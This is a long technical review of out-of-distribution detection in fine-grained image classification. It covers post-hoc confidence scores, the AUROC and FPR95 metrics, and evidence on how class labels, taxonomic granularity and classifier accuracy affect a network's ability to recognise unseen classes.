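# Out-of-distribution detection in fine-grained classification and the training objectives that support it

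## Recognising inputs from classes a model has never seen

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned in training. Suppose a bird classifier has learned to tell 200 species apart from photographs, and someone shows it a 201st. A useful system would report an unknown bird or pass the picture to a person. An ordinary classifier cannot do either. It has one output for each of the 200 species, and its last step, a function called softmax, turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 100%. Since the whole 100% goes to known species, the classifier labels the new bird as one of them, usually one it resembles. In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) suspected that this constraint makes such networks overconfident about things they have never seen.

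Classifiers often assign a high probability to one class even when an input belongs to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the top digit received an average probability of 91%. Softmax applies an exponential to the network's raw scores, so a modest lead in raw score becomes a large lead in probability. In the same experiments, however, unknown inputs tended to receive a lower top probability than known ones. A detector can use that difference even when the probabilities are unreliable as measures of confidence, as long as known inputs usually score higher.

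### Kinds of unknown input

A model's known classes are the ones it learned. An input from a known class is in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other class is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) numbers the training labels from 1 to K and the labels of OOD inputs from K+1 upwards.

This definition depends on an image's class, not its appearance. A robin in fog, or a pencil drawing of one, is still a robin and so still ID. Researchers call such a change in appearance covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes semantic shift. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe that most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift. Under covariate shift, users normally want the classifier to keep identifying the robin. Exceptions include medical systems whose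 users would rather have them reject any image that departs from the training data.

Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. For a bird classifier, a new bird species is fine-grained OOD because it is the same kind of thing as the known classes, while a car or a butterfly is coarse-grained OOD. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on both kinds and found fine-grained OOD much harder. On three of the four datasets, every detector tested rejected fewer than 30% of the fine-grained OOD inputs.

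Masana and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction in 2018 under other names. They proposed "novelty" for an input from an unknown class that is related to the known ones, such as a new breed shown to a network that specialises in dog breeds, and "anomaly" for something unrelated, such as noise or a patch of background. Their practical example of a novelty was a local traffic sign missing from the training set of a car that reads signs. This novelty is dangerous because the car may act on a wrong reading. Most research at the time dealt with anomalies, which Masana and colleagues expected to be the easier case, and Li and colleagues still described the fine-grained problem as under-researched in 2026. The two vocabularies differ in that novelty in the 2018 sense can include an unfamiliar view of a class the network did learn, which the class-based definition treats as ID.

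General benchmarks also label unknown inputs as near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on how similar they are to the known classes. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) follows OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. One of its training datasets is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD inputs come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two broader collections of everyday things, and the far-OOD inputs are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. A porcupine from CIFAR-100 is more similar to a cat than a house number is, but a porcupine and a cat differ far more than two sparrow species of the same genus do, so results on near-OOD inputs may not carry over to fine-grained ones.

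### Open-set recognition and the held-out class design

Much of the relevant evidence comes from a neighbouring field, open-set recognition. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the task as returning, for each image, a distribution over the known classes and a separate score for whether the image belongs to any of them. Yang and colleagues regard this as the same problem as OOD detection in classification, and the differences they list are mostly matters of convention. Open-set researchers divide a single dataset by class and discourage the use of extra training data. Researchers in OOD detection usually take the unknown inputs from a second dataset and allow training on outlier images. They also work on a wider range of tasks, including multi-label classification.

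Researchers in out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition have mostly worked separately. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that methods that do well on one field's benchmarks tend to do well on the other's, so it is reasonable to read the two literatures together.

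Masana and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from the reject option, which lets a classifier abstain when no label is convincing but assumes that the input belongs to a known class. The reject option is meant for a blurred photograph of a known sparrow species, and OOD detection for a species the model has never seen. In practice, a single low score may trigger both. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to predict errors and to find unknown inputs.

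Fine-grained experiments mostly follow the open-set practice of holding out classes. The experimenter removes some classes from a labelled dataset, trains on the rest, and uses the removed classes as OOD inputs at test time. Zhang and colleagues did this with four public datasets. For aircraft they kept 90 variants as known and held out 12, and for cars they kept 150 models and held out 46. They drew three random splits of each dataset because a single split may be biased. For each dataset, they used images from the other three as coarse-grained OOD inputs.

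Vaze and colleagues controlled how difficult the unknown classes were to recognise. In CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, every image is labelled for 312 visual attributes, such as bill shape or breast colour. They trained on 100 species and sorted the other 100 by how closely their attributes match those of a known species, which gave 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard unknown species.

When the unknown images come from a different dataset, a detector may succeed by reacting to low-level image differences unrelated to class. Holding out species from a single dataset mostly removes this shortcut, because the known and unknown images come from the same collection.

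Pre-training can undermine this design by exposing the network to classes that are held out of the final training. Fine-grained classifiers usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection that includes some of the same classes as the fine-grained datasets. Vaze and colleagues therefore started from a network pre-trained without labels on photographs of places.

### When a new class should count as unknown

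It is not always clear that a model should reject an unseen class. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier benchmark in which a model trained on CIFAR-10, which includes the class "cat", was supposed to reject a leopard. This requirement is debatable because the label "cat" does not specify how broad the class is meant to be. A leopard is a cat in one sense, and someone who wants a robust classifier may welcome a model that labels it as one. In research on robustness to subpopulation shift, extending the class in this way is the desired behaviour.

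The labels of a bird classifier determine what counts as a new class. If two very similar sparrows have separate labels, then species is the unit, and a third sparrow species is a new class however closely it resembles the others. Vaze and colleagues describe a fine-grained dataset as having a single "axis of semantic variation". All its classes are variants of one everyday category, so a network trained on a hundred of them has a fair chance of learning what sort of difference separates one class from another. Four classes, such as airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, are too few to learn this from. If a model trained on them rejects bees and babies, its success may owe more to superficial differences between the images. Fine-grained data make unknown inputs harder to detect, but Vaze and colleagues chose such data because they make it much clearer which inputs are unknown.

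### From image to probability

Most of the classifiers in question share the same last stages. The body of the network turns an image $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$, which is a list of numbers, 512 of them in the small standard network ResNet-18. In the usual notation, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, also use, the final layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. From these it computes a raw score, the logit:

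$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training needs a quantity to minimise, called the loss or the training objective. The standard one for classification is cross-entropy. For an image whose correct class is $y$, it equals

$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1, so training pushes the correct logit up relative to the others. The formula includes no term for images from outside the known classes. Genç and colleagues note that it also doesn't explicitly require embeddings of the same class to be close together or those of different classes to be far apart. Metric losses, which act on distances between embeddings, and prototype losses, which pull each embedding towards a vector representing its class, impose such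 requirements directly.

### Scores from a finished model

A post-hoc score is a number computed from a trained model without retraining it. Let $S(x)$ be such a score, with higher values for inputs that look known. The detector accepts $x$ as known if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. The usual choice of $\lambda$ is a value that a high share of known inputs, typically 95%, will reach (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*), so setting it requires no examples of unknown classes.

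Four common scores need only the logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c \qquad S_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

$$S_{\text{max logit}} = \max_c z_c \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their baseline. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Its sign is reversed here so that a higher score still means the input is more likely to be from a known class. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a closely related measure of spread, and its results tracked those of MSP. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score, whose sign is also reversed here, in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

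An invented example with three known species shows how these scores can disagree. The entropy column gives plain entropy, so a high value there suggests an unknown input.

| Photograph | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known species, clear match | 10, 5, 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Known species with a look-alike | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 10.7 |
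| Unknown species | 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 5 | 5.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 5 from every logit of the clear match gives the logits of the unknown bird, so MSP and entropy cannot separate the two. The bird with a look-alike has its probability split between two species, so MSP ranks it below the unknown bird. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues identified this splitting as the reason MSP works poorly when many known classes resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, they found almost no difference between MSP and the maximum logit. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, switching to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC, a measure of detection explained below, from 76.0% to 85.8%.

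Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images that behaves like the clear match and the unknown bird. A network trained on CIFAR-10 produced an MSP of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They explain that MSP loses information because its logarithm equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both of those tend to be high for known inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of this shared signal.

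All four scores depend on unknown inputs producing smaller logits than known ones. Wang and colleagues found some support for this on CIFAR-10 and CUB, where known images had longer embedding vectors than unknown ones, and longer embeddings generally mean larger logits. But an unknown bird that shares nearly every visible feature with a known species could still get a large logit, and then none of the four scores would detect it.

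Other scores ignore the logits and measure distances between embeddings. Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length one, $u = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and compare the test image with all the training images:

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training embedding, with $k$ equal to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The scaling discards the embedding's length, so this score uses only its direction, whereas the maximum logit and the energy score benefit from the length.

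Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Mah}} = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the mean embedding of class $c$ in the training set, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. $\Sigma$ measures how much embeddings vary within a class in each direction. A displacement of a given size counts more in directions where members of a class differ less.

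The reasoning assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Sun and colleagues tested embeddings and found that they do not meet this assumption. Computing the score also requires inverting $\Sigma$, which can fail numerically. Zhang and colleagues got no valid number when they tried the score on their fine-grained datasets.

The choice of score depends partly on the training objective. Triplet loss, a metric loss that compares images three at a time, produces embeddings but no class logits, so Genç and colleagues score inputs to such a network by their distance to the nearest training embedding. A network with prototypes can use negative distances to the prototypes as logits, and MSP and entropy can then be computed as usual. When two losses are tested with different scores, some of the difference in their results may come from the scores.

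### AUROC and FPR95

One of the two measures that recur in the experiments is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random known input gets a higher score than a random unknown one, so guessing yields 50% and perfect separation yields 100%. It does not depend on a choice of threshold.

FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. The name is short for "false positive rate at 95% acceptance", where "positive" means "accepted as known". Some authors report TNR95, the share of unknown inputs that the detector rejects at the same threshold, which equals 100% minus FPR95.

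Suppose a test set has 20 photographs of known bird species and 10 of unknown species. A threshold that accepts 19 photographs of known species accepts 95% of them. If it also accepts 4 photographs of unknown species, FPR95 is 40% and TNR95 is 60%.

The AUROC of this detector depends on where those four unknown birds rank among the known ones. There are 200 ways to pair a known bird with an unknown one. Suppose that 18 known birds have the highest scores, followed by the four unknown birds, the last two known birds, and the other six unknown birds. The top 18 outscore the unknown bird in all 180 of their pairs, and the last two outscore six unknown birds each. The known bird therefore scores higher in 192 of the 200 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 96% even though the detector accepts four of the ten unknown birds. If those four instead score above every known bird, FPR95 is still 40%, but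 each known bird outscores only six unknown ones and the AUROC drops to 60%. A few known images with unusually low scores are enough to lower the threshold and make FPR95 much worse, while AUROC changes little because it averages over all pairs.

Real detectors show the same gap. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.88% for MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, yet at the 95% threshold MSP rejected only 32.47% of the house numbers. The two measures can also rank scores differently. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, MSP had a better AUROC than energy (91.89% against 90.96%) but a worse FPR95 (48.49% against 35.59%). Zhang and colleagues report both AUROC and TNR95, and consider TNR95 better for telling detectors apart because a high value is harder to reach.

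Neither measure accounts for how rare unknown inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is less suitable when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose the detector with a TNR95 of 60% screens 1,000 photographs, 10 of them of unknown species. It rejects 6 of the 10, along with about 50 of the 990 known birds, so about 90% of its rejections are false alarms.

### Four views of what makes detection possible

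Researchers disagree about what a classifier needs before any of these scores can work well. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, argue that the known classes set the limit, because a network becomes sensitive only to the differences that separate its own classes. By this argument, an unseen dog breed is a fair test for a model that has learned many breeds from ImageNet, but not for a CIFAR-10 model, whose labels do not distinguish breeds. Vaze and colleagues found that detection improves along with ordinary accuracy, and suggest that a good enough classifier may need no special training. Masana and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy and propose replacing it with a loss that shapes distances between embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that training lacks examples from the region right next to the known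 classes, and create them by mixing known images with outliers. These views differ on whether the loss still matters once two networks are equally accurate, and on whether images of the known classes alone can teach a network where those classes end.

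## The view that class labels decide what can be detected

Cross-entropy trains a network only to separate the classes in its label list. If every dog is labeled "dog", failing to distinguish a beagle from a collie does not increase the loss. A score computed from the trained network may then contain no information about breed, whatever its formula. The network could still learn breed features by accident, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why training would remove them. Long and colleagues give a proof for a simple classifier and then test the conclusion on photographs of dogs.

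They find the usual definition of semantic shift, the appearance of new classes, too vague, because "beagle" is plainly a new class if the known classes are "collie" and "husky" but not if they are "dog" and "ice cream". They propose calling a difference semantic if the training classes differ from one another in that respect, and covariate if they do not. Image background is therefore covariate for a model that recognises objects and semantic for one that recognises scenes.

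### The space of differences between classes

Suppose there are $k$ known classes, and the inputs of class $i$ scatter around a centre $\mu_i$ in a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. The Semantic Difference Space is the span of the differences between the centres:

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \mu_2-\mu_3,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

The space $\mathcal{S}$ is spanned by the differences between class centres, so with $k$ classes it has at most $k-1$ dimensions. The directions orthogonal to $\mathcal{S}$ make up the covariate space $\mathcal{C}$. All class centres have the same component in $\mathcal{C}$, because the difference between any two of them lies in $\mathcal{S}$. If this also held for the embeddings of a classifier with 200 bird species and 512 features, at least 313 of the 512 dimensions would be covariate.

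Proposition 1 concerns a linear classifier with softmax that minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. Training drives all of its weights on $\mathcal{C}$ to zero. To see why, rotate the coordinates so that each axis lies either in $\mathcal{S}$ or in $\mathcal{C}$, and take a coordinate $x_j$ in $\mathcal{C}$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight $w_{ij}$, which connects $x_j$ to class $i$, is

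$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - \mathbb{1}[y=i])\,x_j\big] + \lambda w_{ij}$$

The value of $x_j$ is independent of the class. If the classifier also gives each class an average probability of $1/k$, the expression simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, x_j) + \lambda w_{ij}$$

A positive weight makes $p_i$ rise with $x_j$, so the covariance should be positive, and a negative weight should make it negative. Long and colleagues assume this rather than prove it, because softmax makes the covariance hard to compute. Both terms then have the same sign as the weight, so every step of gradient descent moves the weight closer to zero. Intuitively, a weight on a coordinate unrelated to the label only adds noise to the prediction.

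Theorem 1 follows quickly. If two classes have centres with the same projection onto $\mathcal{S}$, the classifier produces identical distributions of outputs for them, however far apart the centres are in $\mathcal{C}$, so any score computed from those outputs has an AUROC of 50%.

### A worked example in four dimensions

Long and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four known classes in a four-dimensional space. The class centres, in units of a constant $\sigma$, are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). They differ only in the first two coordinates, which therefore span $\mathcal{S}$. After training a linear classifier on samples from these classes, Long and colleagues measured how well three scores separate an unknown class from the first known one. The third score, GradNorm, uses the size of a gradient computed for the input. The distances in the table follow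 from the coordinates.

| Centre of unknown class | Distance to nearest known centre | MSP AUROC | Energy AUROC | GradNorm AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 2 | 50.7% | 51.1% | 50.6% |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.83 | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.8% |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 79.3% | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| (0, 1, −1, 1) | 2.24 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| (0, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | 79.6% | 74.8% | 76.4% |

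The unknown class in the top row coincides with a known class, so no method could detect it. The class at (1, 1, −1, −1) also goes undetected, although it lies 2.83 units from its nearest known neighbour. The class at (0, 1, 1, 1) is only one unit away but lies halfway between two known classes, so the classifier splits its probability between them and MSP falls. Smaller shifts in the same direction are harder to detect. MSP reached 59.1% at a quarter of a unit and 71.7% at half a unit.

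Detection in this setting requires a shift inside $\mathcal{S}$, but such a shift isn't sufficient. An unknown class at (2, 2, 1, 1) would differ from all four known classes within $\mathcal{S}$, yet it would lie further from the decision boundaries than the class at (1, 1, 1, 1), so a linear classifier would be more confident about it than about the training data. Long and colleagues call an unknown class tractable when its distance from every known class within $\mathcal{S}$ exceeds some minimum. This definition doesn't consider which side of the known classes the unknown class lies on.

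The theorem also covers only scores that depend on the classifier's outputs. Long and colleagues left out scores that use features because the features in this setting are the four raw coordinates, and a nearest-neighbour distance would reflect a shift in any of them. A deep network computes its own features, and experiments are needed to test whether those still contain the covariate differences.

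### Dog breeds merged and kept apart

Long and colleagues count 126 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet set. They picked 100 breeds at random as known and held out the other 26. They trained one ResNet-18 to classify the 100 known breeds separately. They trained another, also with 100 classes, on a single "dog" class that merged those breeds and 99 classes of other things. They then tested how well each model could distinguish test images of the known breeds from images of the held-out ones.

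MSP reached an AUROC of 51.4%, close to guessing, with the breeds merged and 74.0% with them separate. The gap was similar when Long and colleagues repeated the experiment: three random choices of breeds gave averages of 50.1% merged and 73.9% separate, and nine training runs on one choice gave 51.6% and 73.9%. None of the nine other post-hoc scores, including one based on nearest neighbours in the embedding, exceeded 52.8% on the merged model in those nine runs. So the embedding also loses breed information, at least as far as these scores can measure.

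During training, the energy score's AUROC rose along with classification accuracy when the breeds were separate classes, but stayed near 50% throughout when they were merged. A network can get better at its own task without getting better at detecting a new breed if the task doesn't involve telling breeds apart.

Accepting a new breed is not clearly an error for the merged model, as with the leopard and the class "cat", so the 51.4% is best read as a limit on what a user can expect from a model with coarse labels. The two models also differed in more than their labels, because the merged one trained on 99 extra classes of images. If it kept all the dog images, its "dog" class was roughly a hundred times larger than any other, whereas the proof assumes balanced classes.

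A further test used non-dog classes that neither model had learned. MSP scored 81.1% on the merged model and 95.2% on the breed model. Long and colleagues explain that such objects carry no breed information and so stand out from every breed. But the two models were probably tested with different known images. In the first version of the study, the known images in this test came from the merged model's 99 non-dog classes. The breed model had not learned those classes, so its known images would have to be dogs. Long and colleagues do not specify which known images each model received in the later version. An ice cream is easier to tell from dogs than from 99 assorted objects, so the 14-point gap does not show that fine labels help with very different inputs.

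Their ImageNet experiment isolates the effect of the labels better, because they kept the same images and replaced each of the 1,000 labels with its parent category. The best AUROC among their detection scores fell on every OOD test set, although the size of the drop varied a good deal from score to score.

Outside OOD detection, *SL-Ground* (2026) trained object detectors on Stanford Cars with one of three kinds of label: body type, brand or exact model. Detectors trained on body types scored near zero average precision (AP, on a scale of 0 to 100) when they had to identify brands or models. Those trained on brands reached at most 13.7 AP on exact models, while the new detector reached 86.0 when trained on exact models. These detectors had to name the finer class, which is harder than noticing that it is new, but the result is consistent with the one for the merged dogs.

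### Objects, drawing styles and the assumptions of the proof

Labels can also differ in what they describe. DomainNet contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. Long and colleagues treated 300 of its object classes as known and held out 50, along with one style, the quick line drawings called Quickdraw. They trained one model to recognise the object and another to recognise the style. The table gives the AUROC of MSP, averaged over three random choices of classes.

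| Model trained to recognise | Detecting new objects | Detecting the new style |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 74.5% | 80.3% |
| Styles | 52.3% | 94.0% |

The model trained on styles can barely detect new objects, as the theory predicts. The results for the model trained on objects do not fit the theory. Style is covariate for this model, so its AUROC for the new style should be near 50%, yet it detected the new style better than it detected new objects. Its AUROC for the new style reached 94.0% with ODIN, a refinement of MSP.

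One explanation is that style and object identity aren't independent in real pictures. A line drawing lacks the colours and textures that a network uses to recognise a bus, so changing the style also changes the object features. Long and colleagues similarly suggest that training on ImageNet may have brought unintended factors into a network's Semantic Difference Space, to explain why MSP separated clean images from artificially corrupted ones with an AUROC of 78.6%. They may well be right, but if every detectable difference counts as part of the space, no result could contradict the theory. The dog experiment is stronger evidence because the prediction was made in advance from the labels alone.

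The results of the dog experiment fit the proof better than the experiment's setup does. The proof assumes that each class is one Gaussian cloud, but a class of 100 merged breeds is a mixture of many. It also assumes that breed features have the same distribution in every class, which is hardly possible for ear shape when the classes include dogs and ice creams. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is simplified and rely on the experiments to show that its conclusion holds for deep networks.

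Theorem 2 goes some way towards closing this gap, since it allows the model to be any function rather than a linear one. It assumes that the input features are independent of each other and that the right answer depends only on the semantic ones. Let $c_j$ be a covariate feature and suppose the model's expected loss is below $\epsilon$. Then, within any region of inputs where the model $f$ changes smoothly with $c_j$, its sensitivity to that feature cannot everywhere exceed

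$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\right| = \frac{4\epsilon}{P\,\kappa\,p_m\,w^2}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that an input from the training distribution falls in the region, $p_m$ is the lowest density of $c_j$ there, $w$ is the region's width along $c_j$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that relates the loss to the size of the model's errors. A model with a very low loss must therefore be nearly insensitive to covariate features wherever training data are plentiful. Where training data are scarce, $P$ and $p_m$ approach zero, so the bound grows without limit and no longer constrains the model.

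OOD inputs often lie where training data are scarce. A new breed may be an exception for the merged model, because its coat, ears and size probably fall within the range covered by 100 other breeds. A line drawing may fall outside the range of a training set of paintings and photographs. This would explain why the merged model fails to detect new breeds while the object model detects a new style. The explanation is only an inference from the formula, and the experiments do not test it.

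### New species at increasing distances

The dog experiment compares two extremes on a small network. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, examined the steps in between with iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. The dataset was large enough for them to train ResNet-50 networks, which are larger than ResNet-18, from scratch. This avoided the risk that pre-training would include held-out species.

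They built one test with 745 known bird species and another with 1,501 known insect species. They sorted the unknown species by the number of steps up the biological tree to the nearest ancestor shared with a known species. At one step, the unknown species belongs to the same genus as a known one. At two steps it shares a family, at three an order, and at four only the class, such as birds. Species five or six steps away are other animals, and those seven steps away are plants and fungi.

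Detection was hardest for species one taxonomic step from the training species and generally became easier with distance. For new species from a known genus, a single network trained on species labels reached an AUROC of 68.0% on birds and 75.3% on insects, using the maximum logit. The trend reversed between six and seven steps. Lang and colleagues suspect that plants are harder to detect as new because so many of the training photographs show birds and insects in front of them.

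These figures show a limit of the view that class labels decide what can be detected. The networks were trained on species labels, which match the differences they had to detect, but they still performed only moderately well. In the terms of the theory, a new sparrow differs from the known ones within $\mathcal{S}$, but only by a small amount, and possibly in a direction that makes it resemble one of them even more strongly. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the network assigns a new species to a similar known one with high confidence.

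Lang and colleagues trained separate networks on the same bird photographs, labelled by species, genus, family or order. When the label level matched the unknown birds' taxonomic distance from the training birds, the AUROC was as follows.

| Unknown birds | Matching training label | AUROC with matching label |
|---|---|---|
| New species in a known genus | Species | 68.0% |
| New genus in a known family | Genus | 76.0% |
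| New family in a known order | Family | 77.4% |
| New order | Order | 73.2% |

Training with labels finer than the matching ones improved detection in every row where finer labels existed, and species labels were best throughout. Even a network that only has to detect an unfamiliar order of birds does better if it has learned to distinguish individual species.

The Semantic Difference Space is one possible explanation for the benefit of finer labels. If the centre of a genus is an average of the centres of its species, then the difference between two genera is a combination of differences between species. The space from species labels therefore contains the space from genus labels and is usually larger. Lang and colleagues give another explanation, taken from Vaze and colleagues: finer labels also made the networks more accurate, and more accurate networks detect unknown classes better.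 When they converted the species network's predictions into genera, families and orders, those predictions were more accurate for known birds than the predictions of networks trained directly on those groups. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the finer labels changed both the available distinctions and the accuracy.

### Adding or suppressing the hierarchy

Lang and colleagues also kept the species labels fixed and changed what else the network had to learn. One variant added outputs for genus, family and the higher groups, and trained all of them with cross-entropy, which encourages related species to share features. The other variant did the opposite. Its loss was

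$$L = L_0 - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$$

where $L_0$ is the cross-entropy for species, $L_t$ is the cross-entropy at the $t$-th coarser level, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The extra outputs try to predict the coarser groups, while the body of the network learns features that make those predictions fail. The intention is to favour features specific to one species over features that related species share.

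| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: AUROC | Insects: accuracy | Insects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Hierarchy encouraged | 66.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% |
| Hierarchy suppressed | 67.6% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 76.6% |

The AUROCs are for new species in a known genus, averaged over five networks. Suppressing the hierarchy gained 1.9 points for birds and 1.3 for insects, and it pushed the new species further from their closest known relatives in the embedding. It also made more distant species harder to detect. Encouraging the hierarchy gained 1.3 points over plain training on both groups in these single-network results, which is more than the reported variation between runs, although Lang and colleagues conclude that it does little for fine-grained detection.

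Accuracy on the known species hardly changed between the three rows. When Lang and colleagues increased the suppression weight further, accuracy fell, while detection improved for a while and then declined too. So neither the labels nor the accuracy fully determines what a network can detect. But changing the objective in this way moved AUROC by only a point or two, compared with the 22-point difference between merged and separate dog breeds.

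### When labels help, and when finer ones do

A network can learn useful distinctions without class labels. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) compared training with and without labels by treating images as points in a graph. Without labels, links connect altered copies of the same image, such as a crop and a blurred version. Labels add links between images of the same class. The structure of the graph determines the embedding.

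Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much labels reduce detection error. The bound rises as the links between unknown and known images get stronger, so labels should help most with near-OOD inputs. In their example, a model that knows Ragdoll and Sphynx cats needs the labels to tell a Scottish Fold from them, but may separate a dog from all these cats without labels.

To test this, Du and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with and without its labels, then fitted a linear classifier to separate known from unknown embeddings. When they fitted it on a collection of unrelated images, labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 points, to only 67.7%, for near-OOD inputs from CIFAR-10, and by 6.06 points for far-OOD inputs. When they fitted it on examples of the dataset it had to reject, the near-OOD AUROC was 85.9% without labels and 89.0% with them. A real detector would not have such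 examples, so these figures measure how much information the embeddings hold. Most of that information was there without labels, because the unlabelled objective already requires the network to tell one image from another.

This weakens the claim that labels decide what a model can detect, but a broader claim about the training objective still holds. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) contains a theorem for training without labels that resembles the one for merged breeds. If the unlabelled objective is statistically independent of the labels that define the known classes, OOD detection is guaranteed to fail. In both cases, detection depends on whether the objective trains the network to keep the distinction between known and unknown.

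Finer labels do not always improve a classifier. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to sort images into two broad groups, using either the two group labels or eight finer ones. The finer labels gave better accuracy on the broad groups when training data were scarce relative to network size. With more data, the broad labels gave better accuracy.

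Whether finer labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. In a smaller test with four CIFAR-10 classes, finer labels never helped to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, since a network can do that without distinguishing a cat from a dog. They consistently helped when the groups were cats with trucks and dogs with cars, because that task already requires most of the boundaries between the four classes. Pirovano and colleagues measured accuracy, not OOD detection, but their result bears on how Lang and colleagues explain their results on birds. If finer labels improve detection by making the classifier more accurate, the benefit should shrink or disappear where they don't improve accuracy. Detection could improve even there if finer labels help by widening the set of differences that the network represents.

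## The view that an accurate ordinary classifier is enough

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are more accurate on their training classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones, and the pattern held for several losses and architectures. One might expect the opposite, because a very accurate classifier is fitted so closely to the old classes. To improve detection, they propose training an ordinary cross-entropy classifier better and using its maximum logit as the score.

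### Accuracy and detection across losses and architectures

Vaze and colleagues began with VGG32, a small convolutional network, and the usual open-set benchmarks of the time. With handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the network learns six classes and has to reject the other four. With TinyImageNet, it learns 20 and has to reject 180. They trained the network in three ways. The first used plain cross-entropy, scored with MSP. The second used ARPL, a loss that learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which is a vector representing everything the class is not. ARPL treats an image as known if it lies far from such a point. The third, ARPL+CS, adds generated samples meant to be confusing. They averaged each result over five choices of known classes and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC.

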